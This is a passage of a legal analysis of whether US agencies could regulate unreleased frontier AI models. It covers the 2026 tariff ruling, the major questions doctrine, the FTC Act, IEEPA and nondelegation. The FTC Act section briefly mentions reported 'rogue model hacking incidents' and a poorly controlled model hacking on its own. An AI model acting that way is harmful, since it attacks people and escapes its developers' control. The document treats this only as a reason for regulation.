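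On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion, and five justices joined the part on the statute's text. IEEPA contains a long list of powers but never mentions tariffs or duties. "Regulate" is a broad word, but it does not normally mean "tax". For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading, but the government conceded that the commission may not tax the trades. IEEPA also applies "regulate" to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

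Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. When Congress has delegated some of its tariff power to the president, it has used words like "duty" and set strict limits. One trade statute, for instance, caps a surcharge at 15% and 150 days. In the half century since IEEPA passed, no president had used it to impose a tariff. The stakes were also far larger than in any earlier case. The government cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion, compared with the $430 billion at issue in *Biden v. Nebraska*. Roberts concluded that the president needed clear authorization and did not have it.

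Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result without relying on the major questions doctrine. She noted that the key provision's nine verbs and eleven objects combine into 99 possible actions and that, apart from the one in dispute, none raises revenue. She also considered how Congress normally delegates tariff power and whether earlier presidents had read IEEPA this way. Justice Gorsuch thought this amounted to applying the doctrine and invited her to reconsider it, but Kagan replied that she still did not accept it.

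An agency predicting votes on a future rule cannot assume that a justice who rejects the major questions doctrine will accept its reading of the statute. Kagan and the justices who joined her object to requiring special clarity from Congress, but they still ask whether Congress would be likely to delegate the power in question. Gorsuch complained that these justices had read equally broad words generously when the subject was pollution or student debt. Levin found this criticism odd because judges can reasonably read one broad statute more generously than another when the context differs.

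Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have upheld the tariffs even if the doctrine applied. President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff on most imports in 1971, and a specialized appeals court upheld it in 1975 under an older statute that also used the words "regulate" and "importation". Congress put those words into IEEPA two years later. Kavanaugh also thought it made little sense that a president could ban all imports from China in an emergency but could not put a $1 tariff on them.

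### What counts as clear authorization

Kavanaugh and Gorsuch used the same four clues to decide whether IEEPA was clear enough and reached opposite conclusions. They looked at whether the president was using an old statute for a new purpose, how earlier administrations had read it, whether the subject was within his usual expertise, and whether the statutory language was oblique.

Kavanaugh thought all four clues favored the president. Gorsuch thought only the one about expertise did. He pointed out that the relevant words had been in one statute or the other for 85 years, and that a president had used them to defend a tariff only once. He also thought "regulate" was so general that it could cover most of what a government does.

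Gorsuch added that the clues are not a checklist and that an agency may lose even if one of them strongly favors it. He cited the tobacco case, in which the newness of the power the FDA claimed counted heavily against it.

Neither Gorsuch nor Kavanaugh would require Congress to use particular words. Gorsuch said that a phrase such as "tax on imported goods" would have worked as well as "tariff". But he does want specific language, whereas Kavanaugh was willing to find clear authorization in a general phrase whose history supported that reading. A new statute has no such history, so a court would have to rely more on its wording.

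### Emergencies and foreign affairs

Roberts rejected the government's argument that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes because Congress writes them broadly to cover the unforeseen. He noted that the Court had already turned down nearly the same argument in *Biden v. Nebraska*, in a majority opinion that Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito joined. He also quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The rulings on evictions and OSHA's mandate likewise came during a declared emergency. An agency would therefore be unlikely to escape the doctrine just by calling AI an emergency.

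The government has a better chance of avoiding the doctrine by invoking foreign affairs. In *Learning Resources*, Kavanaugh's second ground for upholding the tariffs was that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. He reasoned that Congress often deliberately gives the president flexibility in dealing with other countries, so courts should read such statutes in the ordinary way. The justices divided as follows.

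| Justices | Did IEEPA authorize the tariffs? | Use of the doctrine | Foreign affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | No | Applied it | No exception for tariffs; left other powers open |
| Barrett | No | Applied it as part of ordinary reading | Joined Roberts |
| Gorsuch | No | Applied it as a clear-statement rule | Joined Roberts; doctrine may be weaker where the president shares the power |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Did not use it | Did not address it |
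| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Found the authorization clear | Would not apply it |

Three justices would therefore exempt foreign affairs, three would not exempt tariffs, and three did not say. Roberts's reasoning was fairly narrow. The government had conceded that the president has no peacetime tariff power of his own, so there was no presidential power for a court to respect. Roberts expressly set aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

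If a court accepted that a rule concerned foreign affairs, six justices might decline to apply the doctrine. Kavanaugh's group would decline because of the subject, and Kagan's because it does not demand special clarity in any field. The government would then need to show only that its reading of the statute is the best one. It could still lose, since these six justices split evenly on whether IEEPA authorized the tariffs.

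What counts as foreign affairs is much less certain. Gorsuch thought Kavanaugh's exemption would cover almost anything a president could use to influence other countries, whatever its domestic effects. He asked whether *West Virginia v. EPA* was a foreign affairs case, given that climate change is a global threat, and whether the pandemic cases were too.

Gorsuch would look instead at which branch holds the power. The doctrine would not apply when the president uses only his own constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces. It might apply with less force when he and Congress both have authority over a subject. It would apply as usual when all his authority comes from Congress, as with tariffs. Kavanaugh replied that trying to identify the president's independent powers in each case would be "jurisprudentially chaotic".

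Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, applied Gorsuch's test to the controls on advanced chips that the Biden administration adopted under ECRA in 2022. The Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce, so the president has no authority of his own to stop a company from selling civilian technology abroad. He might have some authority over sales of technology with clear military uses, because he commands the armed forces. Del Terzo also noted that Congress wrote ECRA specifically for export controls and put more limits in it than in IEEPA, so the mismatch that defeated the tariffs may not arise. Gorsuch's test is a useful way to sort the cases, but no other justice joined his concurrence, and the Court may not decide them that way.

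*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a 2026 student note in the Harvard Law Review, proposes that courts apply the doctrine whenever the executive tries to reshape the domestic economy, even if it gives a security reason. The worry is that presidents have learned to present domestic policy as national security. In 2018, for example, the first Trump administration put tariffs on steel and aluminum after the Commerce Department found that imports threatened the military's supply, although the Defense Department had concluded that they did not.

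The Harvard note acknowledges an objection by law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman that courts may not be able to separate a measure's domestic side from its foreign side. This would be difficult with AI, since a rule about what happens inside an American laboratory might also be meant to keep a dangerous model away from a foreign government. The proposal is an argument about what courts should do, and the Supreme Court has not adopted it.

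### Two accounts of the doctrine

Gorsuch and Barrett both voted against the tariffs under the doctrine, but wrote separately to argue about what it is. Gorsuch regards it as a clear-statement rule, which means a court won't read a statute in a certain way unless the text is clear, even if that would otherwise be the best reading. In his view, the rule's purpose is to protect Article I of the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. If a court wrongly reads a doubtful statute to give the president a new power, Congress will find it very hard to take back, because he can veto the bill.

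He argued that the rule is much older than its name. *Kirk v. Nowill* (1786) involved a company of knife-makers to which Parliament had given broad authority over its members. The company adopted a bylaw letting its officers search workshops and seize bad work, and they took some forks. Lord Mansfield held that a power to confiscate property was "extraordinary", so Parliament had to grant it expressly. American courts later treated railroad commissions similarly. In his account, *Chevron* was the exception because it resolved doubts in the agency's favor, and the Court has now returned to its earlier practice.

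Barrett thinks the doctrine is just part of reading a statute in context. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The parent's words cover the trip, but most people would not think the parent had authorized it. Similarly, Barrett said, a reasonable reader of a statute knows that the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and expects Congress to make the biggest policy choices itself.

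Gorsuch replied that the example works only because the babysitter is acting on the parent's behalf. If one parent said the same thing to the other, the trip might be fine. He argued that the reader must therefore already be relying on a special rule about delegated power. Barrett answered that judges should not pass over the most natural reading of a statute to discipline Congress, and asked "who are we to get in the way?" if the Constitution allows Congress to give away a power.

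The difference would matter for a statute that, on its most natural reading, gives an agency a major power but only in general words. Gorsuch would probably rule against the agency. Barrett might uphold the rule if the context supported it, because she accepts that "less obvious" clues can be enough. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* (Troutner, 2026) gives two examples of such clues from Barrett's earlier opinion: a history of similar actions and an unusually large budget.

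The disagreement between Barrett and Gorsuch matters more now that *Loper Bright* has made the best reading of a statute decisive. Barrett treats the major questions doctrine as one way to find that reading, whereas on Gorsuch's account an agency could persuade the judge that its reading is the best and still lose.

### Counting the votes

Max Sarinsky of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, who had co-written a brief in the case asking for more guidance, looked for majorities across the separate opinions in *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published in Notice & Comment. He concluded that at least five justices, and probably six, think the doctrine applies only if the claimed power is unheralded, transforms the official's role, and has great economic and political significance. He also concluded that at least five justices, and plausibly eight, favor something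 like Barrett's contextual reading over Gorsuch's clear-statement rule.

Sarinsky's vote count on the triggers is plausible but uncertain. Roberts discussed all three features, but he never said that each was necessary, and he also gave considerable weight to the fact that the power to tax belongs to Congress. To reach five votes, Sarinsky has to include Kagan's group of three justices, which did not apply the doctrine. Those justices would not extend it to a case missing one of the features, but they would also be unlikely to apply it when all three were present.

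A company challenging an ordinary domestic rule would need five votes to apply the doctrine. Kavanaugh's group said major economic and political significance typically triggers it, and considered novelty only later, as a clue to whether the authorization was clear. Gorsuch suggested in *West Virginia v. EPA* that political significance alone, or billions of dollars in private costs, could be enough. That makes four justices who might apply the doctrine to a rule that was significant but not novel. The challenger would then need only Roberts or Barrett, and neither said in *Learning Resources* that all three features must be present.

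Sarinsky's second count is partly right. Barrett and Kagan's group provide four votes for reading statutes in context without a special demand for clarity. Roberts may be a fifth. He quoted Barrett's earlier concurrence three times and never quoted Gorsuch's, but he ended by requiring "clear congressional authorization", and Gorsuch joined his opinion in full.

The opinions do not support a count of eight, because Kavanaugh, in dissent, treated the doctrine as more than a way to find the best reading. He wrote that it is "distinct" from routine interpretation and makes a difference only when the government would otherwise win, and he described it as a "thumb on the scale" against the president. Counting Gorsuch, four justices favor a stronger doctrine and four oppose it, with Roberts in between.

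Levin thought the decision left the doctrine looking "more tenuous". Nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have decided any issue differently without it, and Levin called Barrett's support for it "nominal at best". The doctrine does seem to have been unnecessary to the outcome, since six justices found the ordinary arguments sufficient. But it probably has more support in domestic cases than the decision suggests. The three dissenters refused to apply it to foreign affairs, and one of them, Kavanaugh, wrote that he remained a strong proponent of it elsewhere. Counting Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, six justices still accept it in some form when a domestic agency claims a major new power.

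Lower-court judges have begun to draw on different opinions from the case. According to Troutner, Judge Wardlaw of the Ninth Circuit seemed to read the decision as requiring a clear statement, while Judge Bove of the Third Circuit cited Kavanaugh's dissent on a separate point about what Congress's silence implies. In another case, the Trump administration claimed that it could detain all undocumented immigrants without a bond hearing, however long they had lived in the country. Troutner reports that a federal court in Pennsylvania held that this reading of the immigration statute violated the major questions doctrine. Del Terzo notes that Congress and the president may both have some constitutional authority over immigration, so at least one court has applied the doctrine in a field where Gorsuch suggested it might be weaker.

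## Would rules on unreleased models raise a major question?

A developer that wanted to use the major questions doctrine against the example rule would probably argue like this:

1. The economic and political stakes are vast.
2. No agency has claimed this power before.
3. The power would transform the agency's role.
4. No existing statute clearly authorizes the rule.

Under the major questions doctrine, a rule on unreleased models is unlawful if it relies on an extraordinary power that no statute clearly grants. High stakes, novelty and a change in the agency's role make a power extraordinary, though a challenger may not need to show all three.

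A court can strike down part of a rule and leave the rest in place, so the argument might succeed against Part C (approval before a model automates AI research) and fail against Part A (reports). Its chances against Part B (tests and security before in-house use) might fall somewhere in between.

### How much is at stake

Mark and Scher write in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that they have "no doubt" a system of government approval for AI models would trigger the major questions doctrine. As economic evidence, they cite private investment in AI, which passed $100 billion in 2024 alone.

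That figure measures the whole industry, but a rule may put very little of an industry at risk. In *Economic Significance in the Major Questions Doctrine*, Lam (2024) collected the economic facts that courts mentioned in major questions cases and some related ones. She found no fixed threshold. Courts have mentioned different combinations of the number of people or companies involved, the size of the industry, the cost of compliance and the effect on the wider economy. The table gives six of her cases.

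| Case | What the Supreme Court mentioned | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Brown & Williamson* (2000), tobacco | An industry forming "a significant portion of the American economy" | The industry |
| *Utility Air v. EPA* (2014), greenhouse gas permits | $147 billion in permitting costs; millions of small sources, including schools and churches | The rule's effect |
| *Alabama Realtors* (2021), evictions | Nearly $50 billion in rental aid, as a proxy for the moratorium's impact | The rule's effect |
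| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), vaccines | 84 million workers; billions of dollars in compliance costs | The rule's effect |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), power plants | Billions of dollars in compliance costs; dozens of coal plants closing | The rule's effect |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), student debt | A cost to taxpayers of $469 billion to $519 billion | The rule's effect |

The industry's size mattered in the tobacco case because the FDA's claim of authority put the whole industry at stake. The Court reasoned that if tobacco products were drugs, the FDA would have to ban them, since it could not find them safe.

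For Part A, then, a court should look mainly at what the reports would cost. Suppose six developers each spend $20 million a year on them, enough to pay about fifty people $400,000 each. The total would be $120 million a year, or about 1/400 of the figure in the eviction case. Part A would still be a "major rule" under the Congressional Review Act, where the threshold is $100 million a year. But dozens of rules pass that threshold in a typical year, and Lam notes that such definitions do not bind the courts.

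The cost of Part B would depend on how strict the tests were and how long they took. A week of testing before anyone in the company could use a model would be a nuisance. Security that could keep out a foreign intelligence service could be very expensive, and might push the total past the "billions of dollars" in private spending that Justice Gorsuch has suggested is enough on its own to raise a major question.

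Part C is different because Commerce could refuse approval. If a developer's plans depend on AI doing much of its research, a refusal could destroy a large part of what its investors paid for. The industry's value is then a fair measure of the stakes, as it was for tobacco, so Mark and Scher's $100 billion figure becomes relevant.

Commerce's own defense of the rule might also support the argument that it raises a major question. To justify Part C, Commerce would probably argue that AI systems that build better AI systems could cause a catastrophe. A developer would reply that a question of that size is for Congress to decide. In the tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts similarly used the government's own projections as evidence that the stakes were enormous.

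Commerce could not safely play down the danger, though, because a developer might also claim that the rule restricted speech. More frightening evidence would help the government answer that claim, even though it would hurt the government under the major questions doctrine. Mark and Scher expect that the government would have to show a "compelling" interest to defend some restrictions on models. They think courts would more readily accept a concern about biological weapons than one about losing control of AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

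The political stakes are harder to measure. As an appeals court judge in 2017, Brett Kavanaugh listed "the degree of congressional and public attention" among the signs of a major rule, along with the money involved and the number of people affected. AI gets plenty of attention. A developer could also cite the AI bills that Congress has considered but not passed. In *West Virginia*, the Supreme Court counted Congress's repeated rejection of similar programs against the EPA. Still, most of the debate is about whether the government should restrict AI, which Part A does not do.

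### Whether the power is new

No federal agency has licensed in-house software research, so Part C looks new however one describes it.

An executive order on AI that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, makes this harder to deny. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. A developer would quote this disclaimer even though it covers only one section of the order and so is not an admission that no statute allows licensing.

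The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that the administration then created a licensing system anyway. It points to the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models later that month, and to reports that in July the administration approved a broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

These events would give Commerce little help with Part C. They concerned the release of models, they are only months old, and the Center itself says the president acted without explicit authority from Congress. The tariff precedent that persuaded Justice Kavanaugh was decades old, and an appeals court had upheld it.

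Part A has a much longer history. In 1914, Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a general power to demand reports from companies. The FTC used it in January 2024 to question five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about their AI investments and partnerships. BIS has surveyed defense-related industries for decades.

Part B falls in between. The federal government regulates security inside some private laboratories. It controls access to certain dangerous pathogens and toxins under the Federal Select Agent Program, even in laboratories that never sell anything. The FTC has also sued companies that failed to protect their customers' data. Commerce could present Part B as the same kind of safeguard applied to a new danger. But Congress passed a statute about pathogens before anyone regulated the laboratories that held them, and a developer would say Congress has passed no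 such statute about AI models.

The answer depends heavily on how generally a court describes the agency's power. Any rule about a new technology is unprecedented if described narrowly enough. A court could describe the same rule as a reporting requirement for AI training, which would be new, or for industrial activity, which would be very old. In *Biden v. Missouri*, the majority described the hospital vaccine mandate generally, as infection control. Justice Kagan defended this approach in her *West Virginia* dissent, arguing that Congress writes broad statutes so that agencies can deal with new and big problems.

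The general view describes Part A fairly, because a report about AI training is much like a report about any other company activity. But it does not keep Part C from raising a major question, because even "approving private research before it happens" is a power that agencies have only where Congress has named the danger, as it did with nuclear reactors.

### Whether it would change the agency's role

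Commerce already collects data from industry, and through BIS it decides whether companies may export sensitive technology. Part A would add one more subject to its data collection.

Part B would have the Commerce Department regulate in an area where it now relies on persuasion. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes technical standards, including some for AI. Mark and Scher point out that NIST's statute repeatedly refers to voluntary commitments and gives it no power to enforce its standards or punish anyone for ignoring them. If Commerce made similar standards compulsory inside laboratories, it would be exercising a power that Congress did not give NIST.

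Part C would make Commerce a supervisor of private research. In the eviction case, the Supreme Court tested the health agency's reading of its statute by asking what else that reading would allow, such as ordering free grocery deliveries for the sick or making manufacturers give away computers so that people could work from home. Part C would do badly on the same test. If a general power over technology or security let Commerce require approval for AI research because the results might be dangerous, it is hard to see why Commerce could not also require approval for research on drones, viruses or chip design.

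Part A passes more easily. A power to ask questions about all those subjects would be broad, but the government mostly has it already.

### The FTC Act

An agency needs a statute that covers its rule, whether or not the major questions doctrine applies. For its actions on AI models, Commerce has relied on section 705 of the DPA, which covers information, and ECRA, which covers exports. The FTC Act and IEEPA are the most plausible alternatives.

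Section 5 of the FTC Act, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Since 1994, the FTC has been able to call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, "substantial injury to consumers" that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Recklessness alone would therefore not make AI research unfair. These limits apply to both the FTC's rules and its individual cases. The FTC may consider public policy, but not as its main reason for finding a practice unfair.

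The word "likely" lets the FTC act before anyone gets hurt. The Institute for Law & AI suggests the FTC's data security cases as a model for AI. In those cases, the FTC argued that a company acts unfairly if it fails to take reasonable care of its customers' data. Most of the companies settled and agreed to adopt particular security practices and let outsiders audit them.

The FTC might therefore argue that a developer must guard an unreleased model against theft, because a thief could use it to defraud or hack consumers. It could also argue that a poorly controlled model might do the hacking itself. The Center for American Progress refers to "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents", which suggests that the danger is real.

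Several steps still separate careless research from an injured consumer. In the data security cases, the consumers had entrusted their own information to the company, and the theft itself exposed them to fraud. If a criminal uses a stolen model to empty someone's bank account, the victim may never have dealt with the model's developer. The FTC can pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive people, but a developer whose model is stolen did not give it to anyone.

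Section 5 might thus support a narrow version of Part B, limited to protecting models that could plainly be used against consumers. It would not support testing for every dangerous capability. The Institute reports that commentators have called it an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development, which the FTC has not traditionally dealt with. It also would not support Part C, because the power to forbid unfair practices does not include the power to require permission for fair ones. The Institute thinks the FTC could build something like a licensing system out of individual settlements, but its argument concerns commercially released models.

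Section 6(b) suits Part A much better. As codified, it lets the FTC order companies to file "annual or special" reports on their "organization, business, conduct, practices, management" and relations with other companies. Those words don't require a sale, a consumer or a suspected violation. Training a model is part of a developer's business, and letting the model write code for its successor is one of the developer's practices. The FTC may also order a "class" of companies to file reports, and that class could be the developers of the most capable models.

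Congress has excluded some industries from the section. Banks are mostly exempt, and the FTC may study the insurance business only if a congressional committee asks it to. Congress therefore knows how to exclude an industry, and it has not excluded AI.

The section's drafters did not have AI in mind in 1914, but that matters less here than it would for a licensing power, because the text covers companies in general, whatever they make. A court would have to read an exception into it to exclude AI research.

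Only the FTC can use Section 6(b), so it would have to issue Part A instead of Commerce. The FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential business information. It may share them with federal law enforcement agencies, but only for law enforcement purposes, and an office assessing national security risks might not qualify.

Speed could also be a problem. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. Mark and Scher calculate that this can take 208 days. The industry's small size would help the government here, because orders to six named developers would fall below the threshold of ten.

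### IEEPA and the 2019 supply-chain order

IEEPA lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" various dealings during an emergency, including the use of property as well as its sale. This could support a rule about in-house models, but only if a foreign country or a foreign national has an interest in the property. The emergency must also come at least in substantial part from outside the United States.

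A model that an American company trains, keeps and uses in the United States ordinarily meets neither condition, because the company owns the model and any danger from it starts in the company's own data center.

An argument that foreign shareholders bring an AI company's property under IEEPA would be weak, because shareholders do not own the company's property. SoftBank, a Japanese company, holds a large stake in OpenAI, for instance, but does not own OpenAI's models. If the government could treat every asset of a company with foreign shareholders as foreign property, IEEPA would cover much of the American economy. A court would hardly need the major questions doctrine to reject that reading, although the doctrine would make the rejection easier.

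IEEPA is more useful when the developer is foreign. In January 2024, Commerce relied on it to propose that American cloud companies report any foreign customer whose transaction might result in a powerful AI model with malicious cyber uses. Such a report could reveal a training run long before anyone released the model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the proposal caused much less controversy than the reporting duties for American developers, probably in part because the president has more authority over dealings with foreigners and both parties agree on keeping advanced AI from China.

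The Institute also suggests that the government could use IEEPA to require American developers to pass safety evaluations before they sell AI services abroad. But a model that never leaves the company involves no such sale. The government could perhaps bar a developer from selling its older models abroad until it had tested its unreleased ones, but this would use a power over foreign trade to control domestic research, which would be risky after *Learning Resources*.

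Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued under IEEPA in 2019, lets Commerce block the purchase, installation or use of information and communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" if the technology poses an undue risk. Because the order covers use, it could reach some work inside a laboratory. If an American company built a private research assistant from a Chinese model, Commerce could probably investigate and might be able to stop the company from using it, even if nobody outside the company saw it. The order would not apply if the company built the assistant from its own model on trusted hardware.

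None of these powers would authorize the whole example rule. Section 6(b) could support Part A if the FTC issued it, and section 5 might support a small piece of Part B. IEEPA and the 2019 order could cover in-house models with a foreign owner, customer or supplier. Neither the FTC Act nor IEEPA would let an agency require an American company to get approval before using its own model for research.

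The doctrine may therefore matter less than the four-premise argument suggests. If section 5 does not cover most of Part B on an ordinary reading, a developer can win without proving that the stakes are vast. The doctrine would matter if an agency relied on a statute whose broad words seemed to cover an unreleased model.

### Does the doctrine threaten AI rules in general?

Some commentators have feared that the doctrine would block almost any regulation of AI. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), a commentary by two former Federal Communications Commission officials, compared the doctrine to a shark in the water. They considered a 158-page bill from Senators Graham and Warren to create a commission for digital technology, and said nobody knew whether the commission's important decisions would survive in court. The Supreme Court had said that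 the doctrine was for "extraordinary cases", but in their experience every company about to lose insisted that its case was extraordinary.

The uncertainty was real and remains. But the commentary also warned that the major questions doctrine might be used to strike down efforts by Congress itself. This misdescribes the doctrine, which is satisfied if Congress plainly gives a commission the power it claims.

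Its authors understood that Congress could write a more explicit bill, but doubted that it could pass. They had worked on the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and recalled that its ambiguities were essential to getting the votes. This is their best argument, because a compromise vague enough to pass may give an agency too little authority to act.

A Brookings commentary offered some evidence that the Court was not limiting the major questions doctrine to extraordinary cases. It said the justices had used the doctrine against policies on housing, vaccination and student loans in the short time since *West Virginia*, but the eviction and vaccine rulings came before that case. The commentary also raised the possibility, ironically, that the doctrine might be just an excuse to strike down Democratic policies. The tariff decision makes this less plausible, since three conservative justices applied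 the doctrine to a Republican president's main economic policy.

Mark and Scher make a narrower and stronger case. They study government approval for training and releasing models, and a system for classifying AI research. They conclude that agencies can regulate particular uses of AI, such as in aircraft or medical devices, but that no agency has the power to impose "upstream restrictions" on the most advanced models, so Congress must delegate it. They would presumably have preferred to find that existing law was enough, because they favor strong regulation and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

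Mark and Scher's conclusion is right about Part C and most of Part B, but it doesn't follow that reporting duties also need a new statute. They discuss information collection mainly to show that it would not restrict the release of a model, and that makes it easier to defend.

Some scholars think courts should use the doctrine sparingly. *The Major Questions Doctrine: Unfounded, Unbounded, and Confounded*, in the California Law Review, calls major questions "a regrettably ill-defined term". *The Major Questions Doctrine* accepts that the Court is unlikely to abandon the doctrine, but argues that the justices should apply it "restrictively rather than expansively". Law review articles don't bind courts, but the Court's own words about extraordinary cases also suggest restraint, as does its decision to let the hospital vaccine mandate take effect.

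A restrictive approach would help Part A most. If a demand for information from six companies were extraordinary, it is hard to think of a rule on an important industry that would not be.

A statute that covered only the use of AI, or only its development, might create further problems. The law firm MBHB's *Constitutional Collision*, on the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, advises that a federal law will have to distinguish clearly between using AI and developing it. Part C concerns both, because the developer uses one model to develop another. If Congress gave an agency power only over "use", a developer could say that its research was development, and the agency would first have to argue about the definition.

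### How each part would probably fare

Part A is the safest from a major questions challenge. Its direct costs are modest, agencies have demanded similar reports for more than a century, and nobody has to stop work. A challenger could point to the political attention to AI, and a judge who thinks political significance is enough by itself might agree. But most judges would probably treat the case as an ordinary question of whether the statute covers the reports. The FTC would have a good case that section 6(b) does, while Commerce would need a statute of its own.

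Part B may or may not raise a major question. A short list of security measures for a few companies looks like ordinary regulation, but a requirement to prove that a model has no dangerous capabilities before anyone may use it looks much more like a license, particularly if the company can't tell in advance what would count as proof. Even without the major questions doctrine, an agency relying on the FTC Act or IEEPA would probably lose on most of Part B, because the text of those statutes isn't broad enough to authorize it.

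Part C is the most exposed to a major questions challenge. The stakes could be as large as the industry, no agency has used such a power, and Commerce would take on a job it has never had. Calling the rule a national security measure would not clearly help, since the rule would govern what an American company does with its own model in its own building. Justices Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about what the doctrine is, but both would very likely rule against Part C under existing law. Justice Kagan rejects the doctrine, but she would still look for statutory text that gives Commerce this power and would have trouble finding it.

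## The nondelegation doctrine and the limits on what Congress can hand over

An act of Congress that is worded clearly enough can overcome both a *Loper Bright* challenge and a major questions challenge, but it can still hand over too much power. Suppose an act let the Secretary of Commerce "permit or forbid any AI research as the Secretary sees fit." Those words plainly authorize Part C of the example rule, which requires developers to get approval before using a model to automate AI research. A developer challenging Part C would have to argue that the act itself is unconstitutional.

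The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. The Supreme Court has long held that Congress may not transfer this power to anyone else, a rule known as the nondelegation doctrine. Congress may let an agency make choices in carrying out a law, but only if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide those choices.

### How it differs from the major questions doctrine

A court that applies the major questions doctrine reads the statute narrowly and rejects the agency's rule, but the agency can still use the statute for smaller matters. If the court instead finds a nondelegation violation, it strikes down the provision, and the agency cannot use it at all.

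The remedies also differ, because Congress solves a major questions problem by stating clearly that the agency has the power, and a nondelegation problem by stating the power's purpose and limits. Justice Gorsuch made the same distinction in his dissent in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court's most recent major decision on delegation. He wrote that "No canon of construction can bar the way" if Congress gives up its lawmaking power "clearly and unmistakably".

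People often confuse the nondelegation and major questions doctrines. For example, *Privacy Bill Draft May Violate "Major Questions Doctrine"*, an explainer from NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, criticized a draft bill that would have let the FTC make privacy rules. It warned that the vague rulemaking provision might invalidate the whole law. But a bill cannot violate the major questions doctrine. If the bill had passed and the FTC had read it too broadly, a court would have set aside the FTC's rule and left the law in place.

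Much of NetChoice's objection was about delegation. It complained of "unbounded policymaking discretion" and asked what "reasonable training and safeguards" would mean. A drafter who took the explainer's title at face value might respond by stating more firmly that the FTC has the power, but that would not supply the missing standards.

The major questions and nondelegation doctrines are easy to confuse because both protect Congress's role as lawmaker. Chen and Estreicher argue in *The New Nondelegation* that the major questions doctrine lets judges enforce the principle behind nondelegation without the disruption of striking down statutes. They also wrote in 2024 that a majority of the justices probably wanted to strengthen the nondelegation doctrine or replace it with something stricter, but the Court declined to do either in 2025.

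### The intelligible principle

The phrase "intelligible principle" comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had set tariff rates and let the president adjust them by up to 50% to equalize production costs at home and abroad. The Court upheld this delegation because Congress had given the president a principle to follow. Courts now ask whether a statute makes clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the limits of its power, and whether a judge could tell if the agency had complied.

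When the Court decided *Consumers' Research*, it had found only two statutory provisions that failed this test, both in 1935. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the president ban the transport of certain petroleum products without saying when or why he should. In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, it had let him approve "codes of fair competition" for industries across the country, with little guidance beyond the general aim of repairing and expanding the economy. Clarke (2026), in *Clarke on Justice Gorsuch Meeting the Moment*, adapts a line from the law professor Cass Sunstein to say that the doctrine has had one good year and more than two hundred bad ones.

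In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld a delegation with very little guidance. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to set air quality standards, which affected the whole economy, at the level "requisite to protect the public health". The Court read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor weaker than necessary, which limited the agency's discretion in both directions.

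The Court added that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. Congress can let an agency define a "country elevator" for storing grain with almost no guidance, but it must give much more if the agency's rules will affect the entire economy. Congress could therefore probably let Commerce define "frontier model" for a reporting duty like Part A with very little guidance. If the same definition determined who needed permission to do research, a court would expect Congress to say what makes a model dangerous enough to be covered.

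The Supreme Court nearly made the doctrine stricter in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A 2006 act required sex offenders to register, and let the attorney general "specify the applicability" of that duty to people convicted before the act passed. Herman Gundy, who was one of them, argued that Congress had let the attorney general, the country's chief prosecutor, decide whether the law covered a huge group of people at all.

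Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, read the act to require the attorney general to register past offenders as soon as feasible. She relied on Congress's stated aim of a "comprehensive" national system and its particular concern about some 100,000 offenders missing from the existing registers. She found this limited power easily constitutional, writing that if it was not, "then most of Government is unconstitutional".

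Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. He thought Congress had been unable to agree on what to do about past offenders and had "passed the potato to the Attorney General". In his view, Congress must make the policy itself but may let officials fill in details or find the facts that bring a rule into effect. Under that test, Congress could, for instance, forbid developers to automate research with any model that can copy itself onto outside computers and have Commerce determine which models can, but it could not ask Commerce to decide whether automated research should be legal.

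Justice Alito cast the fifth vote to uphold the act but said he would be willing to reconsider the Court's approach in another case. Justice Kavanaugh had only just joined the Court and did not take part. Sohoni, a law professor writing for SCOTUSblog that day, thought the case mattered mainly because of what the dissent and Alito's concurrence suggested about future rulings. Four justices had shown interest in a stricter test, and Kavanaugh could have given them a majority.

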